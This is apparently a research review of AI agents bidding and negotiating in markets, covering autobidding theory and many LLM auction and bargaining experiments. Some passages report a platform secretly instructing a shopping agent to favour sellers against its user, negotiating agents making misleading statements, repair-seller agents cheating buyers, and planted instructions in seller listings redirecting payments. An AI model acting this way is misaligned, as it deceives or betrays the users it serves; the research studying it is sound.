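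Within-range regret differs from the hindsight regret that learning algorithms keep low. When user 1 honestly reported $40 against a rival with a value of $50, her agent had almost no hindsight regret, since the rival's agent nearly always bid more than $40. She could still have gained $13 per auction by lying, because the lie would have changed what the rival's agent learned. Applying Dube's formula here requires treating the agent's whole learning method as a single action. A loyal agent would then have to account for how its bids affect its rivals' learning, which ordinary low-regret algorithms don't do.

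Dube also measures each user's gain while the other users stay honest. It is still an open question whether everyone exaggerating would be an equilibrium, and how that would affect revenue and welfare.

### A test on 25 language models

Between 11 and 14 July 2026, Dube ran this first-price auction with 25 models as the bidding agents:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and o4-mini
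- **Anthropic:** Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5
- **Google:** Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite
- **DeepSeek:** V4 Pro and V4 Flash
- **xAI:** Grok 4.3, and Grok 4.20 with and without reasoning

The prompt told each model to maximise its client's expected surplus but didn't mention the soft cap, which Dube applied to the bids afterwards. Each model received 25 different reported values, from $50 to $650. Dube then calculated how much clients with real values between $100 and $300 could have gained by choosing the best report.

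With every model, clients could gain by exaggerating the value they reported. Seventeen of the models bid half the reported value every time, up to the $300 maximum. With these models, the most profitable exaggeration averaged 1.76 times the real value and gained the client an average of $5.79 per auction. The smallest gain was $2.24, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gains were lower with some of the smaller models because they bid imprecisely, not because they served honest clients better.

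Much of this result is arithmetic, because once a model bids half the reported value, this cap guarantees that its client gains by exaggerating. The experiment also showed that most of the models found the best bid, so without the cap their clients would have had no reason to lie. The market was very simple, with one rival, one item and no budget. Since Dube imposed the cap, the test can't measure how much users of commercial agents would gain by misreporting.

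A follow-up with five of the models suggests a better way to limit bids. Dube restricted GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Grok 4.3 to bids of a quarter, a half, three-quarters or all of the reported value. All but GPT-4o chose half, which made honest reporting optimal for their clients. GPT-4o chose three-quarters, so its client would have done better to understate her value by about a third.

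Explaining the cap to the models worked less well. When Dube gave them its formula, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their bids almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected, and their clients could gain about $9 to $14 by lying, more than when Dube didn't tell the models about the cap.

### When the seller supplies the agent

Li and Tang describe how, in many advertising markets, the platform runs the auctions, supplies the autobidders and predicts the values they use. The platform also earns more when bids are higher. Suppose its agent bids three-quarters of the reported value in the auction above, with no cap. If a user whose value is $200 reports it honestly, the agent bids $150 and her expected surplus is $25. If she reports $133 instead, the agent bids about $100 and her expected surplus rises to $33.33.

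Dube's theorem applies to this agent as it does to a loyal one, and gives the most she can gain by correcting for its bias. But the theorem can't explain why the agent bids too much, because within-range regret is the same for a disloyal agent as for a clumsy one that makes the same bids. GPT-4o chose the same three-quarters from the menu, although its instructions were to serve the client.

Zero within-range regret doesn't prove that an agent is loyal in the ordinary sense either. If the platform's agent bid $150 whatever the user reported, no lie would help her, so honesty would be optimal. But her expected payoff would still be $8.33 lower per auction than with a bid of $100. The theorem compares only the actions that her reports can produce, whereas the argument for applying autobidding theory to AI agents depends on the agent picking the best of all its available actions.

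The same distinction applies to shopping agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent for a phonograph under $500. Two sellers offer identical products, but the platform behind the agent has secretly told it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. Suppose the favoured seller charges $450 and the other $400. If the user knew this, she could set a limit of $420 and get the cheaper one. But if the secret instruction keeps the cheaper seller off the agent's list, no limit will get her the $400 price. The paper argues that such an instruction conflicts with the duty of loyalty in agency law, which forbids human agents to profit secretly at the expense of the people they act for.

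A user can correct for a biased agent only while the agent's rule stays the same. Dube assumes that the platform commits to a published set of rules and that each agent responds to reports in a fixed way. A platform that noticed users understating their values by a third could make its agent bid a larger fraction of what they report. Users who had been honest would then overpay even more. Dube suggests that a user who can't verify an agent's loyalty should reveal just enough that the agent can reach her best outcome. A budget can also leak to the seller, which is a separate reason to keep it private.

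Checking an agent takes more data than most users have. Computing within-range regret exactly is intractable in the worst case, so Dube estimates it from samples. For an agent that scales values by one number, measuring the gain from lying to within 1% of the largest possible surplus takes on the order of 10,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A platform or an outside auditor could collect that many, but not a user who makes a dozen purchases. The estimate also goes out of date as the provider updates the model, although Dube shows that small changes in the agent's bids change the gain only slightly.

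Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whose interests the agent serves, and Dube leaves open how to certify loyalty. Kolumbus and Nisan expect competition to help, since another company could offer a better agent if the platform's own agent served the platform instead of the user. This works only if users can tell which agent is better and the platform lets outside agents in, which Amazon declined to do with Muse.

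## What the agent knows: values, offers and the other side's secrets

A loyal agent with honest instructions can still buy badly if it misjudges what things are worth or misses most of what is for sale. The sixth premise rules this out. It combines four assumptions behind the theorems about autobidders:

- A bidder knows what each item is worth to her before she bids.
- That value would stay the same if she learned what her rivals and the sellers know.
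- Every item comes into view, so she can at least consider it.
- Nobody can use her budget against her when setting the price.

Ad auctions come fairly close to meeting all four assumptions. The platform does know each advertiser's budget, but in the models it fixes the auction's rules in advance. Each assumption is doubtful for a shopping agent.

### Guessing one user's taste

An ad platform learns to predict clicks from many past impressions, and it can check its predictions. If it gives each of a million impressions a 2% chance of a click, it should see about 20,000 clicks, and a total of only 15,000 would soon show that its estimates were too high. An agent choosing a sofa has a few sentences from its user and perhaps a list of her past orders. It buys one sofa and may never learn whether she liked it. Data about her other purchases may not help much. Shimizu and colleagues found that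 what a model learned from one person's judgements about clothing didn't carry over to hotels.

Sheng and Guo (2026), in *Beyond Independent Values*, had a similar difficulty predicting from a search query what advertisers would pay to appear beside it. On 580 real queries, pricing ads with a neural network that read the query earned no more than pricing them with a statistical model that ignored the text, because a few words contain little information about value. With longer conversations, reading the text raised revenue by 2%.

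An agent whose estimates are right on average can still overestimate the value of what it buys. Suppose ten kettles are each worth $40 to a user, and her agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be $10 too high or $10 too low, independently of the others. The agent prefers the kettle with the highest estimate, which will be $50 unless all ten estimates are too low. The chance of that is about one in a thousand, so the agent will almost always be willing to pay up to $50 for a kettle worth $40. A lower pacing multiplier would reduce what it pays, but the agent would still favour whatever it had overrated.

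### Agents that read the same conversation

If bidders' values are independent, one bidder's value gives no information about another's. If they are correlated but private, they tend to rise and fall together, but each bidder knows her own. For example, two hotels will both pay more for a guest in August. If they are interdependent, as with the oilfield, a bidder would revise her estimate after learning what a rival knew.

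In October 2026, Sheng and Guo tested how closely agents' bids move together. They used GPT-4o mini to write 600 conversations about outdoor gear and to bid for four brands competing for a single ad slot in the assistant's answer. Each agent received its brand's profile, the conversation and a signal about current demand. All the brands saw the same signal, but the platform did not. The researchers varied the signal while keeping the conversation fixed, so the correlation between two brands' bids measured how similarly their agents responded to demand.

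In the main experiment, with two of the brands, the bids had a correlation of +0.66. The researchers then tried seven kinds of prompt and two models. When the prompt asked the agents to judge the conversation, the correlation was +0.78. When it told them to calculate, the correlation was +0.06, and many bids were close to zero. A platform or rival who can't see the prompts may therefore be unable to predict whether bids will be independent. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might still respond to demand when told to calculate.

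Most of the theory doesn't need independent values. The table compares some results from earlier sections when values are correlated but private, and when they are interdependent.

| Result | Correlated private values | Interdependent values |
|---|---|---|
| Without a budget, bidding full value is best in a second-price auction | Holds | Fails |
| First-price markets have a pacing equilibrium with unique multipliers | Holds | Not covered |
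| Adaptive pacing has square-root regret in a stable market | Holds | Holds only if the agent's estimates count as the values |
| Adaptive pacing achieves about half the best liquid welfare | Holds | Not guaranteed |
| Two bidders in a first-price auction should each bid half their value | Needs independence | Fails |
| Bidders who all use adaptive pacing converge (original proof) | Needs independence | Not covered |

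The first four results still hold when bidders' values are correlated, because their proofs work for any values the bidders have. Correlation matters when a bidder has to infer rivals' values from her own, as in the first-price example. Banchio and colleagues showed that the efficiency guarantee can fail completely when values are interdependent.

Results about the seller's revenue often do need independent values. A standard auction designed by the economist Roger Myerson earns the seller the most when values are independent, but the seller can earn more with a different auction when they are correlated, because a high bid from one bidder is evidence that the others would pay more too. In an example from Sheng and Guo, the platform expects one brand to value a slot at 45 cents. After a rival bids 61 cents, the platform raises that estimate to 64.7 cents and can charge the brand more if the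 brand wins.

Their auction, which uses this information, earned 9.2% more than a version of Myerson's that assumed independence. It also sold the slot in 90% of auctions, compared with 70%, so the extra revenue didn't come only from higher prices. When the agents were told to calculate, the gain was 2.5%, and a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price earned more.

In any single auction of this kind, a bidder does best by bidding honestly, even if the platform's estimates are wrong. But the platform bases those estimates on past bids, so a bidder who expects to return has a reason to bid low now and seem less willing to pay in later auctions. Sheng and Guo acknowledge this problem, but they studied auctions without budgets, so they don't show how a budget would affect it.

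### The winner's curse

When bidders' values are interdependent, winning an auction can be bad news about what the item is worth. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses a simple example, given here in dollars. Two bidders compete for an item in a second-price auction. Each privately sees an amount between $1 and $4, with all amounts equally likely, and the item is worth the sum of the two amounts to both bidders.

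A bidder who sees $2 might reason that the other number is $2.50 on average, so she should bid $4.50. If her rival reasons the same way, she wins only when the rival's number is below $2. Suppose it is $1.50. The rival bids $4, and she pays $4 for an item worth $3.50. She loses 50 cents every time she wins, because she pays the rival's number plus $2.50 for an item worth the rival's number plus $2. This is the winner's curse. Her estimate of the rival's number is right on average, but too high in the auctions she wins.

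In equilibrium, each bidder bids twice her own number. The bidder who sees $2 bids $4 and again wins only when the rival's number is below $2. She then pays twice the rival's number, which is less than the item is worth. The winner's average profit is $1, compared with 50 cents when both bid naively.

A single pacing multiplier can't correct the naive bids, because the correction depends on the value the bidder sees. A bidder who sees $1 should bid $2 instead of $3.50, which requires a multiplier of about 0.57. One who sees $4 should bid $8 instead of $6.50, which requires about 1.23.

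Avery and Kagel ran this auction with human bidders in 1997. Beginners bid close to the naive rule, and experienced bidders moved only partway towards equilibrium. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) describes an influential explanation by Eyster and Rabin, in which bidders correctly predict how their rivals will bid but partly ignore the link between those bids and what the rivals know.

Language models are also subject to the winner's curse. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had three copies of a model bid for an item worth between 20 and 29. Each copy saw an estimate of the item's value that could be off by up to 20 in either direction. The winner's curse was worse in first-price than in second-price auctions for all five models they tested: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Llama-3-8B.

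GPT-5 mini, the only reasoning model of the five, deviated from the theoretical bid by an average of 0.08% in first-price auctions with private values, but by 30% with a common value. GPT-4o's deviation rose from 28% to 60%. Most of the common-value figures are based on about 30 bids, and the newest model dates from August 2025.

A buyer may win a used laptop because other bidders noticed signs of a failing battery and bid less. This isn't a concern with an ordinary kettle. If all the bidders' agents run the same model, they may overrate the same listing. The winner then overpays, and the losing bids give little warning because the losers made the same mistake.

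### Offers the agent never examines

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) describes a simulated market in which 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or, in a second version, contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, message them, receive proposals and pay for one.

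The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and smaller open models from OpenAI and Alibaba. When an ideal search tool gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total for customers. Results were worse when the agents wrote their own queries for an ordinary text search, but the commercial models still did better than choosing a random business, or the cheapest one, among those with the right menu.

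Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, the total value to restaurant customers, net of price, fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its outcomes didn't improve.

The agents also chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10- to 30-fold. A restaurant in such a market gains more by answering faster than by cutting its prices. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible when delay would hurt the buyer, but these agents had instructions to find the lowest price.

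Some sellers could also manipulate an agent's assessment of them. Bansal and colleagues gave certain businesses fake awards, fake reviews, or descriptions that told the agent to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two of the small open models, the planted instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the test of longer lists. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists did harm because of both the agents' limits and the study's market design. The market was also static, so agents could not learn from one purchase to the next.

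When agents examine few offers, the equilibrium theorems still hold, but only for the market of offers they examined. An item that an agent never examines can count as worth nothing to that agent, so a first-price market still has a pacing equilibrium with unique multipliers. But any guarantee of half the best possible liquid welfare now means half of what was possible in that smaller market. It doesn't account for the loss to a user whose agent never contacts the best restaurant for her.

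Regret can also fail to capture the loss. Suppose a lamp is worth $50 to a user and costs $45 in the only shop her agent checks but $30 in another. If the agent buys it for $45, its regret is zero when measured only against the offers it saw, even though she could have saved $15.

Pacing can make this worse. An agent that misses most of the good offers spends less than its target, so the pacing rule raises its multiplier. The agent then accepts worse deals than it would if it could see the whole market.

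### Bargaining when one side knows more

Many purchases are negotiated rather than made at auction or at a fixed price. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent exchange offers until they agree or give up. Each side has a limit, which is the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. If the buyer's limit is $2 and the seller's is $1, a deal creates a gain of $1, and the price determines how they divide it.

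Economic theory predicts that if only one side knows both sides' price limits, that side will get most of the gain. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, found the opposite in negotiations over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The agents negotiated for up to six rounds, and in each round both sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer offered at least what the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit knew the range it came from.

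The table shows the buyer's average share of the gain when the buyer didn't know the seller's limit. The columns separate cases where the seller knew the buyer's limit from cases where the seller didn't.

| Model on both sides | Seller doesn't know buyer's limit | Seller knows buyer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% |
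| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% |

With every model, telling the seller the buyer's limit increased the buyer's share by 15 to 18 percentage points. When only the buyer knew both limits, the seller did better, getting 62% to 68% of the gain.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's limit about two-thirds of the time. Informed agents opened with softer offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible and settled for it.

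A GPT-5.2 judge rated how open the informed agents were in what they wrote, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. Their average scores were 1.0 to 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one case, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale where 2 was neutral. A second judge model ranked the experiments almost identically but gave different absolute scores.

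A user shouldn't take this as a reason to reveal her limit. Each test used the same model on both sides, and the ranges never overlapped, so a deal was always possible. Training can also make sellers tougher. After the researchers trained a small Qwen3-8B model to maximise its profit as a seller, it got higher prices and became less honest. With one training method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money.

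Two agents may reach a deal that splits the gain unequally or benefits only one of them. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over bulk orders in which only the buyer knew how much it could resell. They tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. In the main tests, which used the same model on both sides, agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. The weakest model from each company accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest model from each never did.

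In these tests, buyers got on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. But the division depended most on how patient the prompt told each agent to be. If two users have the same values and budget, one may therefore get a worse price because of the model her agent runs on or a line in its prompt.

### Does revealing a budget raise the price?

The answer depends partly on who makes the last offer. In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested bargaining with GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-6 Luna and Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5, and Grok 4.3 and 4.7. In one condition, the agents learned only whether a profitable deal was possible, and in another they learned each other's exact limits.

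In the shortest version, one agent named a price and the other could only accept or refuse. When GPT-5.1 played a seller naming the price, its average share of the gain in completed deals rose from 69% to 97% once both limits were known. When the buyer named the price, the seller's share fell from 27% to 0.4%. With more messages, most models shared the gain more evenly. When limits were known, GPT-6 Sol's deals scored 0.06 with two messages and 0.83 with six, on a scale where 0 gives one side everything and 1 is an equal split. Grok 4.7 was an exception because its sellers still got 98.7% of the gain with six messages if they went first.

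Revealing limits can help agents reach a deal. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agents agreed 93% of the time when they knew both limits, compared with 70% when they didn't. Both sides learned each other's limits, so these results don't show what happens when only the buyer reveals hers.

A shop that quotes a single price has the same power as the seller who goes first in the two-message game. Walmart's spending limits for agents are part of the customer's account, so Walmart already has them. Having the limits does no harm as long as every customer sees the same price, but if a shop sets prices individually, a customer with a $200 limit may pay more than one with a $100 limit for the same item.

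A buyer's offers may reveal its budget even if it never states the figure. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent trained to negotiate with three buyers whose budgets it can't see. In training, every buyer must open at 25% to 30% of the list price, because a high opening offer could immediately reveal a large budget. The seller then has to use its limited messages to find out who can pay more.

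Auctions can also capture less of the possible gain when bidders know each other's exact values and costs. Erdogan and colleagues had three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. The rule matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and completed a trade if the bid was high enough. When the agents knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95% of the possible gain, and Grok 4.7 achieved 97%. When they knew everyone's exact values and costs, these figures fell to 64% and 62%. Sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and many profitable trades failed.

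### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

Sometimes the seller knows better than the buyer what a purchase is worth. A car owner may not know whether her engine needs a small repair or a large one, and the mechanic who diagnoses the problem also sells the repair. Her agent can't calculate the value of either repair without relying on the mechanic's diagnosis.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such markets with GPT-5.1. Four sellers competed for four buyers, and each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be small or large. A cheap repair cost the seller $2 and fixed only small problems, while a full repair cost $6 and fixed either. Solving the problem was worth $10 to the buyer, who could keep $1.60 by staying out of the market.

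If the buyer can check which repair she received, she can tell from the prices whether the seller has a reason to cheat. At $3 for the cheap repair and $7 for the full one, the seller earns $1 either way. But at $4 and $7, the seller earns $2 on the cheap repair and only $1 on the full one, so it earns more by selling everyone the cheap repair. That repair fixes the problem half the time, so the buyer gains only $1 on average.

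The buyers' agents didn't follow this logic. When GPT-5.1 was a seller in single-round markets and had no stated objective, its average prices were $4 and $7, and every buyer bought. When told to maximise its own payoff, it charged $5 and $9 on average, which gave it the same profit on either repair. Nobody bought, although honest service at those prices would have left each buyer with $3 on average. Those sellers often planned to cheat, even though they had nothing to gain from it.

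In markets that lasted 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and nearly all the buyers joined, but fraud continued. With self-interested sellers and no way to check repairs, buyers who could recognise individual sellers averaged $55 between them, about half the $102 they could have had by staying out. They did not use a seller's record to punish cheating. Recognising sellers did help when the sellers had no stated objective, so the effect of reputation was inconsistent. All these results come from one model.

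### Markets designed for agents

Better market rules could make some of the missing assumptions hold. Bansal and colleagues' best agents made near-optimal choices once the search tool had found the right businesses, so more detailed listings might fix much of the problem. A market could also collect offers until a deadline and show them to the agent together, which would remove the advantage of answering first.

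An auction among sellers could also hide the budget. Suppose three shops offer the same lamp for $30, $36 and $45, and the cheapest wins but receives the second-lowest price. The user pays $36 whether her limit is $50 or $500. As in an ordinary second-price auction, each shop's best offer is the lowest price it would accept. This works best when several shops sell the same thing, because with a single seller there is no competing offer to set the price.

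For goods of uncertain quality, an open auction may reduce the winner's curse. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) cites a laboratory experiment in which bidders overcame most of the curse by watching when their rivals dropped out as the price rose step by step. A language model might be able to do the same, though it would still have to interpret the other bidders' decisions.

Other fixes keep bargaining but limit the harm it can do. Liang and Xu recommend automated profit checks for weaker models. Similarly, ordinary code could refuse any price above a shopper's limit. A user could also reveal her limit to a neutral mediator instead of the seller. When Erdogan and colleagues gave a mediator everyone's exact values in a market where agents swapped goods, the results were close to the best possible. In the repair market, making sellers legally responsible for solving the problem led every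 buyer to take part, although some sellers still overcharged.

The first assumption is harder to restore, because the agent can't learn from an auction how much a user will like a sofa. It can show her a few options and ask, but that takes up some of the time she wanted to save. Free returns would make its mistakes cheaper, and it would learn something about her taste from each return.

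## Whether language models bid as the theory requires

The seventh premise is that agents compute their bids correctly. An agent that knows exactly what an item is worth to its user can still bid the wrong amount. Laboratory auctions are a good test of the premise because the researcher tells each bidder its value and explains the rules, so any gap between its bid and the best one is the bidder's own mistake.

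A model that rarely finds the exact best bid may still change its bids in the right direction when the rules change, so it can do badly by one standard and well by another. A market can also leave goods with the wrong people even if no trader in it does anything obviously foolish.

### How far the bids are from the best ones

In one set of auctions, Shah and colleagues had three copies of a model bid against one another, and each copy had its own private value between $0 and $49. With three such bidders, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of value in a first-price auction and full value in a second-price auction. The table shows the average gap between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The figures for people are reconstructed from published summaries of older experiments.

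| Bidder | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |

GPT-5 mini, the only reasoning model tested, bid almost perfectly. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made larger errors in first-price auctions, where a bidder has to work out how far below value to bid, than in second-price ones. But about 92% of people's mistaken bids in second-price auctions are above value, while 81% of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were below it. Underbidding can lose a user items she should have won, but it can't make her pay more than an item is worth to her, as overbidding can.

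GPT-4o also responded to a change in the closing rule as people do. In a simulated marketplace modelled on eBay, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed end, but in only 2 of 30 where a late bid would extend the auction.

The match with people on first-price and second-price auctions is weaker evidence than it looks. A bidder that ignored the pricing rule and always bid 85% of value would bid 27.5% too high in a first-price auction and 15% too low in a second-price auction. It would therefore make larger errors in first-price auctions, as people do.

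### The same habit under three pricing rules

GPT-4o bids roughly like that. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) collected about 11,000 of its bids under three pricing rules and various prompts, again with three bidders. In a third-price auction, the winner pays only the third-highest bid, which here is the lowest. This makes winning so cheap that in equilibrium everyone bids twice her value.

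| Pricing rule | Equilibrium bid, as a share of value | GPT-4o's average bid, as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 67% | 82% |
| Second-price | 100% | 88% |
| Third-price | 200% | 88% |

GPT-4o wrote a short plan before each bid, and under each auction rule, 60% to 68% of these were plans to bid below value. The usual reasoning was that a bid just under value leaves a profit. That makes sense when the winner pays their own bid, but not when someone else's bid sets the price.

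Cutting every bid by the same proportion matters less when a bidder's budget is tight, because pacing corrects for it, just as it corrects for values that are all too high by the same factor. But pacing doesn't correct errors that vary from bid to bid, and some of the second-price bids from the four models in the main experiments missed the true value by $10 to $20.

### Simpler ways to ask for a bid

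Those four models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Zhu and colleagues chose them because they could follow the rules but still made mistakes. The researchers then tried to reduce those mistakes by presenting the same auction differently.

The most effective change was to replace the sealed bid with a clock. The price rises from zero in 50-cent steps, and at each step every remaining bidder decides whether to stay or leave. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out, so the outcome is the same as in a second-price auction. But each bidder only has to check whether the price is still below its value, rather than consider every bid its rivals might make. GPT-4o's average underbid fell from $3.30 to $0.50, and Gemma's from $5.30 to $0.30.

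GPT-5 mini was the best bidder in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, but it failed in the clock auction. Although it stated the right strategy at the start, it never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it made no usable bids. An agent that knows when to drop out still can't help a user if it doesn't take its turns.

Changing the prompt also affected sealed bids. The table shows the average distance from value in second-price auctions, across all four models.

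| Addition to the prompt | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the bidder wins and if it loses | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| An instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| A question about what rivals will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| An instruction to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

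The first two additions explain why honest bidding is safe. Their improvements are not quite statistically significant after correcting for all 20 prompts in the study. The question about rivals did harm because it led the models to use something that doesn't affect the best bid in these auctions.

The plans did not reliably show whether a prompt had improved the bids. None of the 600 plans written after the second addition repeated its point, yet the bids improved. With the worst-case instruction, the share of plans that discussed worst cases rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids hardly changed. A user who judged her agent by how sensible its explanations sounded could easily prefer the less effective prompt.

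### Where small reasoning models lose money

*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, from November 2026, makes the task easier still. Each model gets a value, a menu of five or seven possible bids with an estimated chance of winning for each, and the formula for expected profit. To find the exact best choice, the model only has to calculate the expected profit of each bid and pick the largest.

The study tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 216 menus built from the closing prices of eBay auctions for Palm Pilots, Xboxes and Cartier watches. It showed each menu in three orders. In the main test, every model had to reason for exactly 768 tokens before answering. The wrong answers cost 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned. Because the models wrote out their working, a program could trace each loss to one of four causes.

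| Model | Never valued the best bid | Arithmetic error | Ran out of tokens after valuing the best bid | Finished the list but passed over the best bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2% | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 5% | 2% | 11% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15% | 0% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34% | 4% | 39% | 23% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20% | 3% | 59% | 18% |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 11% | 22% | 6% | 61% |

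Only Granite lost much through bad arithmetic. More often, a model wrote down the correct profit for the best bid, listed no higher profit for any other bid, and then chose a different one.

The set-up caused part of this. When five of the models could stop reasoning on their own, within a limit of 4,096 tokens, they recovered 91% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over the same model without reasoning. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the longer reasoning cost about a cent or less per decision, while the best bid on even the least valuable menu had an expected profit of $1.75. Phi's main problem was having to answer before it had marked its reasoning as finished. Adding the end marker before the answer raised its recovery from 42% to 84%.

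The models also leaned towards the highest bid on the menu. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, it made up 40% to 48% of wrong answers, compared with about 18% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The researchers shuffled the list, so its order does not explain the pattern. The highest bid is the most likely to win but leaves the least profit. More than half of these four models' losses came from choosing it.

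Sellers gain from this mistake. If the rivals bid as they would in equilibrium, switching to the calculator's bids would reduce the seller's revenue by $13,000 to $55,000 per 1,000 decisions. A platform that both sells the items and supplies the agent therefore has little reason to fix the mistake.

A user could catch most of these errors with a simple check. A program compared each answer with the profits the model had written in its reasoning, and substituted the calculator's bid if they disagreed. At 768 tokens, this raised the recovered share of the calculator's advantage from 42–85% to 84–100%.

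### Repeated auctions with a budget

None of these bidders had a budget. The closest test of a budgeted agent is a simulation in *Strategic Bidding in 6G Spectrum Auctions with Large Language Models* (Lotfi and Ghrayeb, April 2026). Sixteen wireless devices in vehicles compete for six radio channels in each of 20 rounds. The simulation uses the same kind of payment rule as the inference auction by Harris and colleagues, so a bidder without a budget does best in any single round by bidding honestly.

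GPT-5 mini bid for one device. Its inputs were its value, its budget, past prices and the results of its own bids. A second device always bid its full value. The other 14 followed a formula in which bids start near the last price and move towards full value after repeated losses.

In the first test, every device received a fresh budget each round, so saving had no benefit. GPT-5 mini won about as often as the honest bidder and earned about the same surplus, as the theory predicts.

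In the second, each device had 15 units of money for all 20 rounds. That would buy 12 channels at the minimum price of about 1.2 units, and competition pushed prices higher. The honest bidder won its last channel in round 4 on average. Devices using the formula lasted until round 12, and GPT-5 mini until round 17. GPT-5 mini also earned more surplus than the honest bidder, because prices fell as its rivals ran out of money. The honest bidder spent too much too early, like the truthful bidder in the introductory example.

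This is good evidence that a language model can pace its spending, but Lotfi and Ghrayeb changed the prompt between the two tests. For the second, they told the model to "maximize cumulative utility while never exhausting the budget before the last episode". The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 mini can follow an instruction to make its budget last, but not that it would have worked out the need to do so without being told. In BAGEN's tests, models usually underestimated how much they would spend.

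The simulation also lacks the most useful comparison, a bidder using adaptive pacing. Such a bidder would also have spread its spending over the 20 rounds, with almost no computation. The model's late bargains depended on rivals that had spent too fast. If every device had paced well, prices in the last rounds would have been higher. The results cover only wins and surplus, so they don't show whether GPT-5 mini bid the same fraction of value each time, as the second premise requires.

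When all 16 devices used a language model to bid, they kept more of the surplus, and the base station that sold the channels earned much less, than when they all bid honestly or followed the formula. A seller that expected honest bids would need to rethink its minimum prices.

### Rivals that don't play the equilibrium

An agent can also lose money by making equilibrium bids if its rivals don't. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* tests this in common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to every bidder but none of them knows its exact value. ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid against programs that imitated either human bidders or equilibrium play. When the agents' estimates of the value were high, they bid below those estimates but not by enough, and suffered from the winner's curse. Feedback on past results reduced the problem. Equilibrium bids were not always the best response to agents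 that bid this aggressively.

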